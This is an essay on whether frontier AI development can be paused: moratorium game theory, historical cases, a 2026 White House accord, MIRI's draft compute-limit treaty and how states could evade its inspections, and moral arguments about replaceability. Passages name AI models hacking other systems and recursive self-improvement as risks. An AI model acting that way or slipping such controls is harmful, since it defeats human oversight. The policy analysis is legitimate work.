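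An unequal race is harder to stop. If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning, it gains by pausing once C is above about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The state behind will not join a pause until C is above about 3.6. When C is between those values, the leader holds back and the state behind tries to overtake it.

States act on what their leaders believe, even if someone who thinks extinction is hundreds of times worse than losing a race might conclude from these figures that states should stop at once. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Roussel and colleagues themselves think the room for a moratorium is limited now, but argue that it is growing because public concern has risen and governments have founded AI safety institutes. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

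The result also depends on the assumed risk. If the same boost in speed carried only a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the lower threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 38. A state that pauses in this model can still build superintelligence later with no risk, which assumes that a pause gives people time to solve the safety problem. The model has only two players, and the researchers expect adding more would leave less room for a moratorium.

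### Seven past cases

The table compares seven cases in which people considered holding back. The entries are rough judgments, especially the numbers of capable actors.

| Case | Capable actors | Cost of entry | Profit | Could outsiders detect it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950s | Two states at first | Enormous | Little, but military advantage | Yes, once tested | Both built it |
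| Particle colliders, 2000 and 2008 | One laboratory each | Very high | None | Yes | Both went ahead |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Many laboratories | Low | Some, years away | Mainly through publications | Paused for seven months, then resumed under rules |
| Influenza, 2012 | A few laboratories | High | Little | Mainly through publications | Paused for a year, then resumed |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | None yet | Very high | Little | Hard at early stages | Nobody known to be trying |
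| Messages to extraterrestrials | Anyone with access to a large transmitter | Moderate | Little | Usually because senders announce them | No agreement, and messages continued |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Probably hundreds of laboratories | Low | Some | Hard before an announcement | One researcher broke the norm |

The number of actors alone is a poor guide to whether research can be stopped. Only two states could build a hydrogen bomb at first, but they feared each other, and both built one. Many laboratories could have continued the recombinant DNA experiments, but biologists depended on one another's approval, and none is known to have continued. People who send messages to the stars don't need such approval, which may be why nobody has stopped them.

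Seven cases cannot show which of these factors matters most, because the cases differ in several ways at once. They are also all famous, so they may leave out dangerous experiments that everyone quietly dropped and moratoriums that a laboratory secretly broke. The cases do refute the claims that nobody can stop research once many people are able to do it and that having few actors is enough to stop it. But none of them shows whether people can stop research that already earns companies large profits.

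## How many actors would have to slow down in AI, and could it be checked?

A handful of American companies could delay the most capable AI by several months, but a delay of many years would need almost everybody to take part. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The researchers want a worldwide treaty, so they may be inclined to make smaller measures look inadequate.

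### Who is in the race?

Six companies signed an AI safety accord at the White House in September 2026. One of them, Nvidia, mainly designs chips. The other five, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (which now belongs to SpaceX), train models at or near the frontier. A slowdown of a few months would need only these five to take part, or six if Microsoft, which also trains models, tried to take their place.

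The frontier developers' closest followers are mostly Chinese. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* names DeepSeek and Z.AI among the companies that have narrowed the gap with the best American models. With others such as Alibaba, Moonshot and France's Mistral, the frontier developers and their followers number perhaps fifteen, a rough count that depends on which companies are included. Many of the Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a later agreement could not recall the models already released.

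Followers get some of their progress from the leaders. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to *distill* American models, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the leaders slowed down, companies that distill their models would have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too.

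Most of the people who could one day repeat today's frontier work have not started yet, and their number grows because the work keeps getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost at which any model could reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and about fivefold a year two years later.

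These are costs of using a model. Building a more capable successor also requires training, which gets cheaper more slowly. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. If that continues, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $2 million in five years, even if chips got no cheaper. That would expand the group able to afford such an experiment from very few companies to thousands of companies, universities and rich individuals.

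The worry is about some later level of capability that is dangerous. Repeating today's work would not in itself be a catastrophe, since people already use today's models without one. But once a few developers had reached the dangerous level, the cost of reaching it would start to fall for everyone else, and with thousands of actors the unilateralist's curse would be very hard to avoid.

### Chips

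For now, the supply of chips limits how many actors would have to slow down. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Even a rich government would need many years to copy those machines. A few governments can therefore decide who trains very large models. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022, and the Netherlands does not let ASML sell its most advanced machines there.

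Chinese developers could still rent the chips by using data centers in other countries over the internet. A government that wanted to shut them out would therefore have to control the use of the chips as well as their sale.

Chip controls reduce the number of developers who would have to agree to a slowdown, but they also make a slowdown harder because they are aimed at China, whose government's agreement matters most. Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society, told KPBS that the obvious question for Beijing is what the safety cooperation the United States wants would consist of while it is denying China computing power.

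### The proposal of September 2026

In his September 12 essay, Amodei proposed three steps, each of which would involve more actors than the one before. A single company can take the first step by letting outside evaluators work inside it with about the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic immediately committed to this step.

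The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The third is for their governments to seek the same agreement with authoritarian states, chiefly China, while taking seriously how hard compliance is to verify. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

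OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI and rents a lot of data center capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea, so within days the people running AI at four of the five frontier developers had backed a slowdown in principle. None of them had agreed to a specific amount or length of slowdown.

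President Trump rejected the proposal the next day. During a visit to Ireland, he said that "negative forces" were raising concerns about "things that won't happen," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. On September 14, he called the concerns a hoax and the calls for government action a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president."

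The Chinese government did not want a slowdown either. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay, which also supported keeping the chip restrictions, a "Cold War playbook." A foreign ministry spokesperson said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global cooperation on AI. The head of China's Ministry of State Security warned about AI that same week, but his concern was powerful American models in hostile hands. European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*), although Amodei had not asked for a halt.

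### Were the companies asking for permission they did not need?

Other critics thought Amodei was protecting his business. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of arguing for concentrating economic power in Anthropic. David Sacks, who has shaped much of the Trump administration's AI policy, called the proposal "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies shape rules that newer rivals can't afford to follow. He added that AI companies had a selfish reason to slow down anyway, since they could owe enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

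Sacks's complaint that such rules would entrench the leading companies is plausible. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," and a company near the front has less to lose than its rivals from an agreement that keeps everyone in place. But he also asked for limits on Anthropic's own speed, and a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy." Both complaints are unlikely to be right about the same rules, since rules that ruined the leading companies would not entrench them.

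Sacks also wrote that he would support a decision to hold back if the companies found their unreleased models frightening, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He is right about Amodei's first step, which Anthropic took alone. Any company is also free to train its next model more slowly, and OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity risks.

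Sacks was wrong that AI companies need nobody's permission to slow down together. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Five companies that promised one another to train more slowly might have to defend the promise in court. Sacks was close to the people who could give them permission.

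The US government has the power to make a frontier developer stop. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Straits Times. It had to use export control law because there is no federal law on AI safety.

### What the companies signed

On September 29 Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump ordered federal agencies that day to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," so the accord covers advanced AI in general.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company is to:

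1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all of this

None of these commitments is legally enforceable, and none limits how large a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord's text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into laws "over time," as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

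The outside audit is the most useful part of the accord, because the companies have mostly tested their own models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. The auditor also only has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended," so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as it intended. This falls short of Amodei's evaluators, who would see the training as it happened. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start."

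The most concrete step between the White House and China was an agreement on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline would not slow AI development, but two governments that already tell each other about accidents would find it easier to discuss preventing them.

In the same essay Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Those arguments mainly address whether a pause is desirable. Whether a pause or pacing is feasible depends on who would join and whether they could check on one another. Pacing may be harder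 to check than a pause, because an inspector can tell more easily whether a company is training a large model than whether it is making progress too fast.

### Has anything slowed?

People outside the companies can see very little that has slowed. Apart from OpenAI's announcement about Astra, the main change is one Amodei reported in November: Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who can check a slowdown but do not cause one. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, according to Basu. Altman said that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions," but it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks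 to humanity," but also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, which investors would probably not pay if they expected much of a slowdown.

Product releases are an imperfect measure of how fast a company is developing AI, because a model released in November may have finished training in August. A company could be slowing its research while releasing products faster than ever, or doing the reverse, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. Rivals who cannot tell whether a company has slowed down have little reason to slow down themselves.

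### What would inspectors look at?

MIRI's draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt on work toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would limit the number of FLOPs, basic arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers, used in training.

| Computation used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Anyone may do it |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval, and inspectors may monitor it |
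| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, except for approved uses such as medicine |

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they propose a strict upper limit on training computation instead. DeepSeek trained a well-known model with about three times that much, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Under the proposal, people could keep using those models but could not modify them heavily.

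To enforce this, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden clusters using sales records, electricity consumption and informants. Smaller clusters could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s take about a week to do a run of 10²² FLOP, so they would need almost two years for a forbidden run of 10²⁴.

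The inspectors would come from the United States and China. For each run in the middle band, one from each country would have to be present and approve it in writing. They would see all the code and data under supervision but could not take any away. The two countries would also have a veto over the treaty's technical staff. This arrangement suits governments that trust neither each other nor an international agency, but it would let each obstruct the other's harmless research.

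There are precedents for much of this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's nuclear missiles, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, never joined the present system of nuclear inspections as a treaty member, but it admits inspectors under a separate arrangement that an AI treaty could copy. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues think that even one secret superintelligence would be unacceptable.

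### Where would detection fail?

The most predictable problem is that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model. If the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take only about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in four years. Those 16 unmonitored H100s could then train it in about nine days. The treaty could lower its limits every year, but eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if possible.

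Sudden inventions are worse, because nobody can adjust the limits in advance. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven, which is about two years of ordinary progress at once. Someone might also find a way to build AI with few specialized chips, which would make counting chips almost useless.

For these reasons the treaty would also forbid some research on algorithms. This would restrict free inquiry much more than a limit on training would. Hans Jonas might have accepted a ban on large training runs, but probably not a ban on working out a better algorithm with pencil and paper. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep a halt from failing. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview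 them and protect informants. But it would be far harder to prove that none of them was still thinking about the problem.

Secret data centers are another weakness. Scher and colleagues doubted that large ones existed in 2025, but a government that comes to see AI as decisive in war would have a strong reason to build one. Detection also doesn't stop a country that cheats openly. Other members could impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the project by other means, which might be hard to distinguish from an act of war.

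The draft may already be partly out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt training before anyone built AI that could do much of the work of AI research. They warned that once such AI existed, inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models, since a model could search for better algorithms without any new training. Amodei says recursive self-improvement has already begun. A treaty signed now would probably need inspectors to check what data centers are running as well as what they are training.

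### How long could an agreement last?

Growing computing power causes a further difficulty. The economist Gan (2026) examines it in *Agreements Have a Clock* with a model of two countries developing AI, in which the follower is six months behind the leader. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months. The monthly risk of catastrophe rises with how capable the AI is and how fast it improves, but safety research reduces it.

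The follower advances partly by its own research and partly by copying. When the leader stops, copying gets harder as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. If *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops, and its own research keeps a constant speed, then:

time to catch up ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

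If copying contributes four times as much as research, the follower takes about twice as long as the original lead to catch up, so a six-month lead gives the leader about twelve months. This is more hopeful than MIRI's estimate, in which the follower catches up in six months. A follower that did all its own research would need only about as long as the original lead.

The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe under several policies. In the slower-pace row, the leader cuts work on making models more capable from 50 to 5 percent of its computing power and raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent.

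| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80 percent |
| The leader keeps to a slower pace while the follower races | 41 percent |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29 percent |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27 percent |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7 percent |

These figures describe scenarios and are not forecasts. The 80 percent assumes that the leader alone would face a 75 percent risk at full speed, a judgment Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The comparisons between the figures are more interesting than their levels. For one year, a pause by both countries is barely safer than a pause by the leader alone, because the follower spends that year reaching the level where the leader stopped, and the model assigns no danger to the follower until then. An agreement would allow the pause to last more than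 a year, whereas a leader that paused alone for that long would lose its lead.

Almost all of the benefit of the longer pause depends on the assumption that the danger ends for everybody when either country finishes, for instance because the winner can protect the world from the other's AI. If the follower instead continues its project until it finishes, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent. This is a good reason for an agreement to cover how countries restart.

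When only the leader slows down, some ways of doing so can make things worse. A rule that capped the monthly risk from the leader's own models would lower that risk but raise the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. This is because the cap slows the leader mostly at the end, when models are most dangerous and a careless rival can catch up.

The model then asks whether either country would cheat. Gan assigns invented values to the outcomes for each: 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 for a country that secretly advances without being stopped in time. If the other country catches it, the race resumes and it gets 1. When the chance of being caught is q, cheating is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2. This equals 2.5 when q is about 0.32. So inspectors who would catch a cheater in time about a third of the time are enough to make cheating unattractive. (They would still miss two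 out of three, which is not much comfort if somebody cheats anyway.)

Inspectors have to find the cheating before the follower overtakes the leader, and this gets harder as the pause goes on because both countries keep installing chips. A country that starts to cheat in the second year has more computing power than one that started on the first day, so it makes the same progress faster. Inspectors then have less time to find the cheating and must look harder, which costs more. But neither country will accept inspection costs greater than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing.

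| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The burden of the agreement passes 1.5 just before month 19. After that, it outweighs the benefit to each country, even though both have kept the agreement and the gap between their best models has not changed. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as those 19 months.

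The 19-month estimate depends on invented values, and Gan says no evidence guides some of them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. The general point is more solid because it depends only on chips accumulating during the pause. Limiting new chips as well as training should make the agreement last longer by slowing that accumulation. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only about 11 months. Scher and colleagues also considered decommissioning existing chips and chip factories. A cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

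An agreement also lasts longer if both countries promise to do the same safety research and let inspectors verify it. This makes cooperation safer, so each country has more to lose by cheating. In one example, the limit rises from about 19 to 25 months. This is one of the few ways to extend an agreement that both countries might like.

The agreement deters cheating only if a country that catches the other cheating would really resume the race. If racing is dangerous enough, it might not. With the 80 percent risk rather than the lower ones used above, the leader would at first rather wait and hope than join a race that will probably kill everyone, so no amount of inspection would deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, the threat to resume racing becomes believable, but by month 10 monitoring has become too expensive, so the agreement works for about four months.

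An agreement to slow down is hardest to reach when the two sides are closely matched. In the model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the original cost of monitoring. American chip controls delay such a close match, but they also give China a reason to refuse an agreement. Better protection against copying might delay it more. Halving the rate at which the follower copies gives the leader about three extra months in the model, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity gives it a little over one. If Chinese developers continue to narrow the gap, an agreement that is barely possible now could become impossible before anyone has tried to negotiate it.

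## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

A company that slowed down alone would probably lose its lead within months, and a rival would then build what it had declined to build. People who work on dangerous technology often take comfort in this. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

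The *replaceability argument* is the claim that people have an excuse for doing something harmful if someone else would do it anyway. In one form, taking part changes nothing:

1. If I refuse, somebody else will do the same thing with the same result.
2. An act that makes no difference to the result is not wrong.
3. So it is not wrong for me to do it.

The other form of the argument is that taking part makes things better. If a developer refuses, someone more careless will lead, and it is permissible to do something harmful if that prevents something worse.

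The two forms of the argument are hard to combine, because the first requires a developer to have no effect and the second requires it to have a large one. A company with enough influence to make the whole industry safer could probably also speed it up.

Both forms are arguments against stopping alone. If all the frontier developers stopped together, no one else could build it, at least until their followers caught up. So a developer who sincerely believes the replaceability argument should welcome an agreement that binds everyone.

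### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known case of this kind in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George is opposed to such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he says that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who will do the research with much more zeal.

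A utilitarian, who judges acts only by how much well-being they produce, will tell George to take the job because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly.

Williams thought this made George responsible for too much, since the keen chemist would be the one doing the work. He also thought it attacked George's integrity. George has built his life around commitments that include opposing these weapons, and a utilitarian expects him to give up that opposition as soon as doing so would have better consequences.

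Williams recognized that integrity has limits. In his companion case, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but will let nineteen go if Jim, a passing traveler, shoots one himself. Williams supposed that Jim probably should, though not obviously. If joining an AI company really lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, that would prevent 80 million expected deaths, and staying out to preserve one's integrity would look self-indulgent.

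But George would improve matters by doing the job badly, or at least without enthusiasm. A safety-minded AI company that wants to influence its rivals has to build models about as capable as theirs. It is more like a George who promises to invent better nerve gas than anyone else and to store it very carefully. (The comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, since nerve gas cures nobody.)

### A bean from every plate

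Glover (1975) examined the same excuse from a utilitarian perspective. He expected most people not to take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but he thought it was very hard to dispute, especially for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He accepted that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference, but he thought people persuade themselves too easily that an act makes none.

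In Glover's main example, a hundred bandits come upon a hundred villagers, who each have a plate of 100 beans for lunch. If every bandit takes a plate, each has stolen somebody's lunch. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each plate, the villagers still have nothing to eat, but each bandit can say that he hurt nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of one bean. Glover's *principle of divisibility* is that each bandit should count his share of the total harm, however thinly he spreads it, and here that share is 100 beans, or one lunch.

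Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that Glover meant this for harms that build up gradually, such as pollution. But an election has a sharp threshold, so further votes for a candidate who already has a majority really do change nothing.

AI research seems more like the bean example. Suppose that 10,000 researchers together create a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people. That is 80 million expected deaths, or 8,000 for each researcher, even if nobody could measure how much any one of them added to the risk.

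This answers the researcher who says "my part is too small to matter," but not the one who says "someone would take my place." If more bandits were waiting behind the hill to replace any who went home, a bandit who left would not save anyone's lunch. Divisibility is therefore no objection to his staying, but most people would still call him a thief if he did.

Some philosophers who write about complicity argue that people can be responsible for joining in a harm that would have happened without them. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the airmen who firebombed Dresden in 1945. More than a thousand bombers took part, so one plane more or less hardly affected the fire. Kutz thinks each airman was accountable anyway, because he deliberately joined in what they all did together. A utilitarian can say something similar. Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same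 moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, but it would be absurd to say that nobody did anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

Glover answered that people overlook side effects. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, as when a party that loses a few voters looks less worth voting for and so loses more. Refusing can also encourage others to refuse. He also considered whether utilitarians should keep quiet about the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, even where it is valid, because people would use it to rationalize terrible behavior.

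That last worry applies well to AI. If a company justifies building AI by saying it is more careful than its rivals, any other founder who believes the same of their own company can use that justification too. Most founders probably do believe it, and those who most overrate their own caution are the most likely to start a company, which is another instance of the unilateralist's curse.

### How replaceable are the people?

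The excuse also depends on a factual claim, that the substitute would do the same work at the same time. Economists would expect this to be only partly true even of an ordinary job. When one more person enters an occupation, pay falls slightly. Some other people then go elsewhere, while employers create a few more jobs. The entrant adds this many workers to the total:

d ÷ (d + s)

Here d is the percentage by which employers' hiring rises when pay falls by 1 percent, and s is the percentage by which the number of willing workers falls. If the two are equal, a new worker adds half a worker. If d is 1 and s is 0.2, because few people have the skill whatever the pay, a new worker adds about 0.83 of a worker.

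Leading AI researchers appear to be scarce in this way. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company would not offer that much to workers who were easy to replace.

Hinton may have been even less replaceable, because he spent decades on neural networks when most of his colleagues thought they were a dead end. Someone else would presumably have made them work eventually, but if he brought the present boom forward by even five years, safety researchers and governments had that much less time to prepare.

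### Safety-minded companies and the race

New companies can speed up AI by drawing in money and talent, and by giving others a rival to fear. Several of the main developers were founded partly in response to another. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk that later came out in court, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He and Musk founded OpenAI with others that year. In 2021 some of its staff left to start Anthropic as a more cautious company. Musk, who distrusted both OpenAI and Google, launched xAI in 2023.

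This looks like one of Glover's spirals. If each new company leads, on average, to half of another, a single entry adds 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two companies in total. Nobody knows the real figure, and some of these founders would have started companies anyway. But the belief that the race is inevitable has plainly helped bring companies into it.

Safety research has sometimes had the same effect. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, published a way to train AI systems from people's judgments about which of two behaviors was better. They hoped it would help make AI do what people want. The method also became one of the main techniques that made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Amodei then helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, which led to ChatGPT.

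Anthropic says it had trained a first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That restraint delayed the AI boom by a few months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. But in September 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying its safety precautions to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. Three years later, when Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise that day.

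The policies and promises suggest that rivals do copy good practices, although governments were also asking for safety policies in 2023. The evidence that these companies sped AI up seems stronger, because anyone can see the models they built. It's still unclear whether they have made the world safer. A faster race among careful companies could be safer than a slower one among careless ones, and we can't observe how the last ten years would have gone without Anthropic.

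### Anthropic's defense

Anthropic relies on the second form of the argument. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's models should behave, calls Anthropic's position "a calculated bet." If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than less careful ones.

Amodei goes further and claims that his "Race to the Top," in which rivals copy a careful company's good practices, could make the overall risk lower than if Anthropic didn't exist. He insists that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

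A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the admission could weaken Amodei's case. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company leads and 10 percent if a careful one does. If a careful company joins and leads half the time, the average risk falls from 20 percent to 15 percent. But if the extra competition adds five percentage points whoever leads, the average returns to 20 percent, and the careful company hasn't reduced the risk. Amodei would need to show that Anthropic's good influence reduces risk by more than its contribution to the race increases it. A list of good practices that rivals adopted is evidence only of the good influence.

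Amodei adds in a footnote that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. This concession is awkward because a critic can ask why Anthropic doesn't stay a little behind the leader, where it would push the field forward less. He could answer that a company in second place has less money for safety research and less influence in Washington. Both claims are probably true, but any ambitious company would make them.

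Anthropic's bet also depends on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. That may well be true whatever Anthropic does alone, but an agreement between Anthropic, its rivals and two governments might change it. Amodei evidently thinks the pace is still open, since he is proposing to slow it.

### The physicist who left Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build the weapon. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalled convincing himself that the only way to stop the Germans from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate.

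Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he said he saw at once how enormous an effort the Americans needed, even with their resources intact, and that Germany could hardly manage it. That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat stayed until late in the year, when it was evident that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once Germany was no longer a competitor.

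The scientists who stayed most often told Rotblat that they did so out of "pure and simple scientific curiosity," the urge to find out whether the theoretical predictions would come true. They thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought these scientists, who had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

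Rotblat's account is the best direct evidence that curiosity kept people working on a weapon, but it is one man's memory of private conversations, published forty years later. Oddly, his list of their reasons leaves out the replaceability argument, which would have been sound, though limited. By the end of 1944 the project had thousands of staff and could easily finish without any one of them, and it did finish seven months after Rotblat left.

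Rotblat had little chance to persuade anyone to follow him. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Glover hoped that one refusal would encourage others, but that requires other people to hear of it.

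Rotblat turned to medical physics and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### The researcher who left Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon posted his reasons for leaving Anthropic on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives," and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

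*Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

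He told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that he had not known Anthropic to compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he expected the pressure to make it cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. If he is right about that, the second form of the replaceability argument is weaker than it seems to people inside the company, because it depends on how much worse the rivals would be.

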